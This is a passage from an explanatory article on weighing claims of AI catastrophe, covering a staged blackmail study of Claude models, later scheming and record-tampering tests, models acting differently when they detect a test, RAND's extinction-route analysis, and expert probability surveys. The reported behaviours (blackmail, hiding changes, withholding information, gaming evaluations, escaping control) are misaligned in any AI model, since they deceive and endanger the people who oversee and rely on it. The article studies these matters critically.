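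Anthropic thought its exact scenarios were unlikely in real life, but expected similar ones to become more common as companies used agents for more tasks. It knew of no case of this kind of misbehavior in real use. By June 2025, researchers had shown that models could misbehave this way and had measured how often they did under extreme pressure, but nobody had reported real-world harm from it.

### A perfect score

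The 96% figure went out of date quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had never resorted to blackmail in the same evaluation. Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, about four months after the larger study.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) stated that the 96% blackmail rate in the test "is not a real-world prevalence rate". A rate of zero would not be one either, because a model that passes this test may still blackmail someone in a different situation or do something else equally harmful.

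The perfect scores also call for caution because they begin with Haiku 4.5, whose results on an expanded version of the test Anthropic did not trust. According to the model's system card, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic chose not to report those results in full because Haiku had often remarked that it was in an evaluation, so its behavior might not represent what it would do in a real emergency. Opus 4 behaved much better when it concluded that it was in a test, so some of the later improvement could come from models that are better at recognizing tests.

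How strongly a lower blackmail rate suggests a general improvement depends on how Anthropic trained the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios much like the test, but Anthropic found that it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic also tried training on conversations in which a model advises people about ethical dilemmas. These conversations looked nothing like the test, yet Anthropic reports that they also reduced the rate to zero. That result is better evidence of a general improvement because the model couldn't have just memorized the answers.

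Researchers have continued to find other kinds of misbehavior. In a 2026 follow-up published on Anthropic's alignment blog, models in simulated workplaces altered records and hid a change to a program's code, among other things. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, a study with Apollo that also used simulations, found that several models newer than o1 withheld or distorted information relevant to a task. The claims "AI models blackmail people" and "Anthropic has fixed the problem" both leave out the conditions of the test.

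### Asking for the steps between software and deaths

Fact-checkers have no test result to look up for the claim that AI could kill everyone. After Coxon and Hubinger made their statements in September 2026, CNN asked in a story carried by Scripps News exactly how software would kill 8.3 billion people in ten years. It compared the forecast with Elon Musk's promise to put people on Mars in "5 to 7 years". Nobody can check that promise yet, but a reporter can find out whether his company has a vehicle that could make the trip or a craft that could land there. A forecast of extinction should also have intermediate steps that a reporter can check.

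Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. This objection doesn't quite fit a forecast with a deadline, because a prediction of extinction by 2036 will be proven wrong if people are still alive in 2037. Her objection is stronger if she means that the forecasters make too few predictions that people can check before the deadline.

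Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, asked for a "chain of physical evidence". He pointed out that designs for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but the weapons remain rare because governments control the materials and police the people who want them. Making a dangerous virus would also require a long series of delicate steps, any of which could fail. An AI system that produced a design would have done only an early part of the work.

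Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, replied that a much smarter system could trick a person into doing the physical work, and noted that scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that software can't act physically, but it doesn't explain how the system would get past the controls on materials that Xing described. Larsen said he found the scenario "very easy" to imagine, but the ease of imagining something is a poor measure of its probability, as Tversky and Kahneman suspected.

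Nate Soares considered the details beside the point, because he thought a system that could improve itself without human help would find methods that people can't foresee. This makes some sense, since a beginner who plays chess against a champion can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. But the beginner's confidence comes from a long record of champions beating beginners, and no such record exists for superintelligent AI. A fact-checker can only mark Soares' argument as a forecast that assumes someone builds such a system and that it has goals people can't live with.

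Reporters who ask for evidence also need to check their own assumptions. The CNN story described nuclear weapons as "generally understood to be capable of killing off all human life", a claim that researchers at RAND, an American research organization, had disputed a year earlier. Khlaaf argued that keeping nuclear facilities physically separate from the internet limits what an AI agent could do, and mentioned that the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian facilities, had to enter on a USB drive. Stuxnet is good evidence that such attacks need physical access, but it also shows that attackers can sometimes get that access.

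Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* quotes Coxon as saying that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey". It also reports a warning from Amodei that is easier to check. He said in September that, within months, a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a network of infected computers and might cause billions of dollars in damage. The warning gives an event, a rough period and a severity far below extinction. By the middle of 2027, researchers should have a fairly good idea whether agents have this capability. Even if nobody has used it in an attack by then, the warning could still be correct, because Amodei said only that it could happen.

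### What RAND's feasibility study answers

RAND's study tried to describe the steps by which AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer explains that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. They also ignored anything short of extinction, including the collapse of society.

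| Route | Could it kill everyone? | Main reason or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not, even with all of the more than 12,000 warheads | People are too numerous and too widely dispersed |
| Engineered pathogens | Plausibly | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Ordinary climate change | No | People could move, if necessary to the poles |
| Much more powerful greenhouse gases | Yes, in large enough quantities | The AI system would have to evade international monitoring |

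Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To cause human extinction by any of these routes, an AI system would need to have that as an objective, control the physical systems involved, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep going after society had collapsed.

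A fact-checker can use these requirements to judge what a laboratory result is evidence for. Apollo's tests of o1 are evidence about concealment, since they showed that a model can hide what it is doing, at least in a simple staged task. They provide very little evidence about whether a model could control chemical factories or operate without people. Vermeer mentions scheming when he argues that someone might eventually build a system that meets all four requirements.

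The study doesn't give a probability. "Plausible" in the table means that the team could not rule the route out, so the chance could be 1 in 20 or 1 in 20 million. Vermeer was skeptical that numerical forecasts are useful for policy, so the omission was deliberate. The study is easy to misquote, either by writing that RAND found AI could cause extinction without mentioning the enormous obstacles, or by writing that RAND found it couldn't, which ignores two of the four routes.

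Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that once people had permanently lost control to an AI system, the system could take as long as it needed, and could even order some people to kill others. If so, isolated communities would protect humanity much less than Vermeer supposes. But the argument assumes that people have already lost control, and most of the difficulty may lie in that step. Evidence about whether people can keep powerful systems under control would do much more to settle this disagreement than evidence about pathogens or warheads.

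The study's conclusions also depend on present conditions. Gulf News quotes the RAND report's finding that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of the safeguards in the systems that command them. The report added that this might change if governments made AI part of the decision to launch. Vermeer argued in the magazine that even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors. A change in the safeguards would affect the finding about whether AI could start a nuclear war, but not Vermeer's point about how many people the war would kill.

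### Why a capability threshold is not a probability

AI developers publish judgments that mostly describe capabilities, though they sound like risk estimates. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making existing kinds and CB-2 for help with making novel ones. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

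The headline "Anthropic admits its AI can make chemical weapons" would misrepresent this statement. "Treats as having" is cautious wording, since a company may apply stricter rules before it is sure that a model needs them. Anthropic did something similar with Opus 4, which it released under stronger protections without having established that the weaker ones were inadequate. The threshold also covers only what the model could contribute to a weapon, not how likely anyone is to get past the safeguards, obtain the materials and do the laboratory work.

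A less capable model can be more dangerous than a more capable one. Suppose one model passes CB-1 but its safeguards block nearly every harmful request, while a slightly weaker model is free to download and has no safeguards. The weaker model could easily contribute to more attacks. Gulf News reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with research that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. Anthropic noted that the same work might have led to better vaccines, so even a count of blocked requests would not measure how many people tried to make weapons.

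The Opus 5 card also rates the model's overall alignment risk, the danger from the model's own behavior, as "very low". This doesn't contradict the CB-1 decision, which is about what people could do with the model's help. A reporter who quoted either one as Anthropic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would misrepresent it.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also requires judgment. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but described this as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. A reader who sees only "not crossed" can't tell how close the model came.

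The threshold a model is judged against can change. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic used to define CB-2 as the ability to help moderately resourced teams with expert support, and now defines it as the ability to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, not a change of substance, but anyone comparing models from before and after the revision should still check that "CB-2" means the same thing in both reports. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later decision, examines whether the published tests support the company's conclusion.

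A test of how much AI helps people needs a comparison group, like the one in the blackmail study. Suppose researchers randomly divide 200 beginners into two equal groups and give them the same harmless laboratory tasks. One group can use the internet and an AI model, and the other can use only the internet. If 12 people succeed with AI and 10 without it, "12% of beginners succeeded with AI" is accurate but makes the model's help seem much greater than it was. The difference is two percentage points, and with groups this small the true effect could be anywhere from a decrease of about 7 points to an increase of about 11. A trial like this would measure the model's contribution much better than a score on a written exam. It would not measure how many people want to cause an epidemic, and its result would apply to the models the participants used, which might be a year old by publication.

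### When a correct check misleads

Fact-checkers deal mostly with AI-generated content rather than warnings of catastrophe. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, says its AI page documents how people use such content to deceive others online. By July 2026 it had published 77 ratings there, 73 of them "False" or "Pants on Fire". Recent ones covered fake photographs of a moon mission and a video that supposedly proved the death of Israel's prime minister. The 95% share of false ratings doesn't apply to claims about AI in general, because PolitiFact chose claims that looked deceptive, and a warning about extinction is a very different kind of claim from a fake photograph.

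Whether a photograph is fake has a definite answer today, but a fact-checker who rated "AI will kill everyone by 2036" as false in 2026 would be making a forecast. The checker can still establish who made the prediction, whether they gave a probability, and whether the evidence they cite exists and shows what they claim. A prediction that fails such a check deserves less attention, though one that passes may still turn out to be wrong.

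Readers can also infer too much from the statement "There is no evidence that this has happened." In June 2025, Anthropic accurately reported that it knew of no real cases of the misbehavior in its blackmail study. But the 2026 breaches showed that a company may know little about what its own models have done until it searches its records. RAND's finding that some people would survive a nuclear war could mislead people in a similar way. Vermeer called such a war "cataclysmic", and the finding is no reason to think that billions would survive.

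A fact-checker also depends on the developer for much of the evidence. OpenAI published the summary of Apollo's tests, and Anthropic designed the blackmail scenario, ran it and reported the later scores. Outsiders can repeat Anthropic's original test because the company released the code, but they can't repeat a search of its private records.

Even an accurate fact-check can be out of date within months. Apollo's reassurance about o1 rested on that model's limited ability to act on its own, and by July 2026 OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face. Anyone who shares the 2024 check to calm fears about today's agents is relying on a limitation that may no longer exist. Someone who shares the 96% figure as a fact about "Claude" is also applying an old result to newer models, and may overstate the danger. "Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs of a staged test in 2025" will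 still be true in ten years because it names the model, the test and the year.

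## Where numerical estimates of AI catastrophe come from

Published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe come from personal guesses, surveys of experts, panels of forecasters, and calculations that multiply the chances of several steps, because nobody can work out the probability by counting past catastrophes. Some of the most alarming survey figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), in which a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years.

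### What the 272 experts estimated

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. In three rounds between September and November 2025, each expert considered the risks in their own field and divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would take no new precautions against AI risks, and once assuming that they would take cost-effective ones.

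Without new precautions, the average chance of catastrophe by 2030 was highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, followed by AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, at 21.0%. With precautions, only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, but all stayed above 5%.

The experts could call an outcome catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or non-physical harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. These outcomes differ greatly in severity. Hurricane Katrina, for example, did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 but killed fewer than 2,000 people. An expert who expected AI to help criminals steal $100 billion and an expert who feared an engineered plague could both have assigned 20 points to "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their severity levels may not match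 across kinds of harm. The 21.5% therefore covers all of these outcomes and can't be read as the chance of mass death or extinction.

The percentages are also means, which a few very high answers can raise. If eight people in a group of ten say 5% and the other two say 80%, the mean is 20%, four times what most of the group said. This matters here because the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

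Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarize expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They recruited specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and the specialists who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than those who don't.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability that at least one of the 18 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, that probability would be 85%, but the researchers expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated. Their categories also overlap, so the 85% would count some disasters twice. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons".

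### Ten percent from AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, describes the latest results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analyzed the answers of 1,580.

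The researchers were asked for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, with no time frame specified. Their median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. In 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, a figure Kestin and Soares also report.

AI Impacts published the new results in September 2026, during the argument over Coxon's resignation, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, so the increase can't be a reaction to the agent breaches or to anything Coxon and Hubinger said. The increase is also smaller than the doubling of the median suggests, because the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few people change their answers. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents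 gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred respondents had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have been below 10%.

The survey doesn't show how much of the 10% is for extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that there is some evidence literal extinction accounts for only a small part, because some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments.

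A survey like this can show how opinion is distributed in a profession. Grace is right that the answers refute the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction. The answers are much weaker evidence of how likely extinction is, because researchers who build AI systems are not necessarily good at predicting what societies will do with them.

### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

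The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people who have been unusually accurate in past forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May 19 to June 10, 2026, without the number of respondents. One question concerned a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. That would be more than 800 million people. The median expert gave these probabilities:

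| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress by 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. A headline that quoted the 10% without its condition would overstate the median expert's view unless that expert was sure of rapid progress. According to *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier post about the panel, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. If the remaining 49% goes to a middle scenario with a risk between 2% and 10%, the overall chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 is between about 4% and 8%. This calculation is rough because it mixes averages with medians, and one reader has objected that the institute misreported the answers about the scenarios.

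The institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, compared with 35% among the public. So the same experts' forecasts can support the headline "AI disaster more likely than not" or "AI catastrophe unlikely", depending on the threshold for harm.

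Experts also thought that if the smaller event happened by 2050, there was a one in four chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives about a 16% chance of the event by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a higher figure, 21.5%, to a single category of risk with a shorter deadline and a much higher death threshold. Part of the gap could come from the difference between means and medians, and part from the harms to democracy and privacy that only Saeri and colleagues counted. The two groups may also disagree. People who study AI risks for a living have often given higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than superforecasters. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

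A panel has an advantage over a single survey because the same people answer many questions, some with early deadlines. Readers can eventually check who was right about those.

### Personal estimates

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some people who give a p(doom) mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Even those who mean extinction specify different periods and conditions, or none.

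| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | None stated | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | None reported | None reported |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10% | AI kills everyone | A decade | None reported |
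| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" | None reported | None reported |

Irving's and Williams's figures appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Williams may not be more pessimistic than Irving, although he appears to be at first. If he thought there was an even chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would reduce the risk to 20%, his overall estimate for those three years would be 45%.

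Hinton's figure comes from International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), which quotes him as calling 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and adding that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. A year earlier, *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady et al., 2025) quoted his estimate of 10% to 20% within three decades. A steady 10% chance per decade would come to 27% over three decades, which is above that range. He may think most of the danger lies in the next ten years, he may have become more worried, or he may not intend the numbers to be exact enough for this kind of arithmetic. Axios quotes him as saying that people who give such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling".

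The estimates readers see mostly come from people chosen for interviews. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* takes Nanda's figure from a series of interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies. Palisade Research, the nonprofit that made the series, admits that the group is not representative, because it approached its own contacts and those who agreed mostly had something to say. Snoswell and colleagues were five experts whom the news site The Conversation asked whether AI poses an existential risk, and three of them said no. With groups this small, an editor could create almost any impression of expert opinion by choosing whom to ask.

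*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to AI Impacts' survey question. The figure in its title matches the latest median answer from human researchers. But the models learned from text that people wrote, which probably included news of such surveys, so their answers are closer to repetitions of human estimates than to 241 independent opinions.

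A personal estimate is most useful when the person explains it. Nanda calls his own figure absurdly high, and a listener can at least conclude that someone who knows the technology well is not confident of safety. But the listener needs his reasons to judge whether he is right to worry.

### Multiplying the steps

People can show their reasoning by dividing the path to a catastrophe into steps and estimating the probability of each. The following example uses invented numbers for a single route, in which an AI system escapes control and kills more than 10% of the world's population by 2050. Each probability assumes that the previous steps have happened.

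1. Companies build AI systems that plan and carry out long projects better than people do: 60%.
2. One of these systems pursues a goal its makers did not intend, and resists correction: 30%.
3. It gains enough money, computers or equipment to act on a large scale: 50%.
4. People fail to stop it before it does serious harm: 40%.
5. The harm kills more than 10% of the world's population: 20%.

The product is 0.72%, or about 1 in 140. Small disagreements about the steps change it a lot, so it is less precise than it looks. Someone who thinks each step is 1.5 times as likely (90%, 45%, 75%, 60% and 30%) gets 5.5%, more than seven times as much.

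The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published the best-known calculation of this kind in 2021. He multiplied six probabilities to get about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. One of the six was a 40% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that companies would still want to use. A reader who would put that chance at 80% can double his original result and see exactly where they disagree with him, which isn't possible when someone gives only an overall probability of catastrophe, or p(doom).

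**Adding a step.** Another factor can only lower the product or leave it unchanged. If someone adds a 50% chance that the system keeps working while the economy collapses around it, 0.72% becomes 0.36%. The lower figure is correct if the original estimates ignored this problem, but if the 20% in step 5 already allowed for it, the calculation counts it twice. A critic can make almost any event look impossible by adding enough plausible obstacles.

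Nate Silver made this mistake in August 2015, when he listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and calculated that an even chance at each would give him about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has survived the first four stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so the chances for the later stages should have been higher.

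**Correlated steps.** The same problem arises if a person estimates each step in the AI example separately instead of assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose it is equally likely that advanced AI will turn out to be hard to control or easy to control, and that this affects steps 2, 3 and 4:

| Step | If control is hard | If control is easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies build the systems | 60% | 60% | 60% |
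| 2. Unintended goal | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 3. Enough resources | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| 4. People fail to stop it | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| 5. More than 10% of people die | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| All five | 2.9% | 0.04% | 1.5% |

The average for each step is the same as in the original list, but the correct result is 1.5%, about twice the 0.72% that comes from multiplying those averages. Nearly all of the risk comes from the case in which control is hard, so research into whether control is hard would change the estimate much more than further work on the average of any one step.

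**Changing the threshold.** In this correlated version, there is about a 7.4% chance of getting through the first four steps. The final answer depends on what the speaker counts as a catastrophe:

| Threshold | Chance after the first four steps | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| More than a million deaths | 60% | 4.5% |
| More than 10% of the world's population | 20% | 1.5% |
| Extinction | 1% | 0.07% |

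Someone with a single set of beliefs about AI can truthfully say 4.5% or 0.07%.

The calculation also leaves out every other route, such as terrorists who use AI to make a weapon. An estimate that includes many steps but only one route will probably be too low, because each added step lowers the total and the missing routes would have raised it.

### How lists and stories change the number

People can give different answers about the same future depending on how a question describes it. Tversky and Derek Koehler explained one such effect in 1994 with support theory, in which people assign probabilities to *descriptions* of events, not to the events themselves. Each description A has support s(A), the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. If B describes the alternative, the judged probability of A is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). A list of specific possibilities reminds people of things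 that a general description does not, so the parts usually receive more support in total than the whole.

Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. Students who gave a single estimate for all natural causes put them at 58% of deaths on average. Others separately estimated heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and other natural causes (33%), and these averages add up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the single estimate averaged 32%, while the separate estimates added up to 53%.

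Listing causes separately can make people's estimates more or less accurate. Natural causes account for more than 90% of American deaths, so the students who considered them one by one gave more accurate estimates, but listing unnatural causes made estimates less accurate. A list could likewise improve the estimate of someone who had forgotten about biological weapons, or lead someone who had already allowed for everything to give too high a total.

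The same thing could happen if someone puts the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% but gives 3% each to a pandemic, a cyberattack, a war and an AI takeover, which add up to 12%. Overlap between the scenarios could explain part of the difference, because a disaster that belongs to several of them should count only once in the total. Saeri and colleagues asked about 24 risks separately, so this effect is a real possibility. Nobody can measure it, because they didn't also ask for a total.

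YouGov found that people were more concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity than about humanity ending from any cause, which is an example of the conjunction fallacy. Professional forecasters can make the same mistake. At a conference in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 of them about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second's was 0.47%. Two events together can't be more likely than one of them, but the invasion made the story more convincing by giving the forecasters a reason for the break in relations.

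AI Impacts' surveys seem to contain an example. In both 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers for the probability that AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and the median was 5%. It asked others for the probability that "human inability to control" advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second figure should not be higher. Chance differences between the groups and people's preference for round numbers may have contributed, but the gap was the same in both years.

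A scenario in which an AI system hides from its makers, bribes a laboratory technician and releases a virus may therefore seem more probable with each detail, although each detail makes it less probable. Readers can still learn from such scenarios about a route to catastrophe they had not considered. But before estimating a scenario's probability, they should estimate the probability of the broader event and treat that figure as an upper limit for every scenario in which the event happens.

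### Vermeer's objection and the survey's critics

Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction, thinks people should stop treating these numbers as forecasts. In *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), he calls them "prophecies" and says each one depends on "critical untestable assumptions about how events will unfold".

His objection is convincing for the last steps of the example above. Nobody has watched a society try to stop a hostile AI system that outperforms people, so the 40% and the 20% are based on almost no data. The objection is less convincing for the early steps, because researchers can test whether AI systems resist correction, and the 2026 breaches provided evidence about whether agents use access nobody meant to give them. A forecaster who separates the steps shows readers which parts of the forecast can be tested.

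The objection also applies to confident reassurance. The columnist who quotes Vermeer writes that AI "is not poised to extinguish humankind". That is also a prediction, and it depends on assumptions about how capable AI systems will become and how well people will control them.

Other critics focus on the surveys' respondents and questions. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a Scientific American article on AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich says he declined to take part because many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objects that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

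Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that nearly everyone who started the 2023 survey finished it. She also found that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence that a few committed activists did not produce the result, but it can't show how people like Dietterich would have answered.

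The latest survey's low response rate makes its results quite uncertain. Across the three versions of the question, about 760 people gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, which is half of those who answered but less than 4% of those AI Impacts invited. The true share among everyone invited is probably much closer to half than to 4%, since most people ignore surveys for reasons unrelated to their views on extinction. But only the 4% figure requires no assumption about the people who didn't respond. Portfolio also mentions a possible bias in the sample. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to find participants.

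Wording is a more serious problem. In the latest survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every *occupation*, the researchers' answer was 2098. The definitions differ a little, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 56 years. Grace also describes an experiment from the 2022 tournament in which people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

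Grace doubts that ordinary respondents write 5% when they mean something tiny, because a person who believed the chance was 0.0001% would enter 0% or 1%. That seems right. She also says she knows of only one experiment that found the effect. However, her reply doesn't rule out that many people have no settled figure in mind and take one from the format of the question, in which case an average of their answers will mainly reflect that format.

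### Whether refusing to guess is better

Grace argues in her *FAQ* that people can't avoid guessing about the future, because every policy is a bet on it. Suppose a minister is considering a safety rule that would cost $10 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster. If she rejects it because the benefit isn't worth the cost, she is implicitly treating the current yearly chance of the disaster as less than 0.2%. If she had to state that figure, experts could question it.

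This is a good argument for asking decision-makers what they are assuming when they choose. It doesn't show that any particular number is reliable, and AI Impacts agrees that the survey results are only rough estimates. The minister doesn't need a precise figure either, because she only has to decide whether the chance is above or below 0.2%. A scientist who isn't making the decision can honestly say that the evidence is too thin for an estimate. The scientist's refusal hides a judgment about the probability only if she then recommends a policy that depends on one.

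Defenders of the high estimates also argue that forecasters have recently underestimated AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an AI system a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. A possible newer example involves the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave AI only a 30% chance of solving one of them by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, though a mathematician who had been working on it disputes how much of the credit belongs to OpenAI.

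AI researchers have also brought forward their estimates of when machines will outperform people at every task, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest. This change isn't yet evidence that they were wrong, because neither date has arrived.

The olympiad result is a good reason to raise the probability that companies will build very capable systems, which is the 60% in step 1 of the invented calculation above. Raising it to 100% would increase the final result only from 0.72% to 1.2%, unless greater capability also made the later steps more likely, which it probably would. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 5% with rapid progress and 1% with slow progress, partly because governments would have less time to adapt to rapid progress. People who think that forecasters underestimate AI can reasonably use 5% instead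 of 1%, but they need a separate argument to reach 50%.

People who predict technology accurately are also not necessarily right about catastrophe. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the short-term questions from its 2022 tournament, it found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy and how high they put the risk of extinction.

### Calibration for an event that happens at most once

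Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. For extinction, nobody can ever make this comparison. If people are still alive at the end of 2036, those who gave extinction by then a 10% chance can say they considered survival nine times as likely. Someone who had thought estimates of 10% and 0.1% equally plausible should become only slightly more confident in the lower one, going from 50% to 53%.

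The best available substitute is a record on other questions. The same people can forecast hundreds of events with close deadlines that bear on the early steps, such as whether an AI agent will break into a hospital's network next year or whether a government will order a company to withdraw a model. They need many questions because low probabilities are hard to tell apart. If a forecaster gives each of 50 independent events a 1% chance and none happens, she may be right, but there would still be about an 8% chance of that result if each event's true probability were 5%.

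Some estimates can be tested within a few years. The institute's experts implicitly put the chance that AI will have killed at least 50 people or done $100 billion of damage in one event by the end of 2031 at about 16%. One result won't show whether that was a good estimate, but it can add to a longer record of forecasts and outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that experts have no such record yet for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can.

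A forecaster's good record on the early steps toward catastrophe would still be little evidence of skill at predicting the last ones. Someone who correctly predicts how often AI agents break their limits in 2028 will deserve more trust about agents, but not necessarily about whether isolated communities would survive an engineered plague.

Forecasters can also check whether their estimates are consistent with one another. Their probability of extinction must not exceed their probability of at least a million deaths from the same cause, and their estimate for extinction by 2050 must not be lower than their estimate for 2036. Their current estimate must also be consistent with how they expect to revise it. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction by 2036 at 10%, and says she would lower this to 5% if more capable agents had become easier to control by 2030, and raise it to 20% otherwise. Her figures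 are consistent only if she thinks there is a two in three chance that agents will become easier to control. If she thinks the chance is one in two, her estimate today should be 12.5%, the average of her two possible future estimates.

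## When severity is a reason to act without a known probability

Nobody can give a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe, but a government may still have good reasons to guard against one. Homeowners buy fire insurance without knowing the chance that their house will burn down, because they know the loss would ruin them and the premium is small by comparison.

### The probability at which a precaution pays

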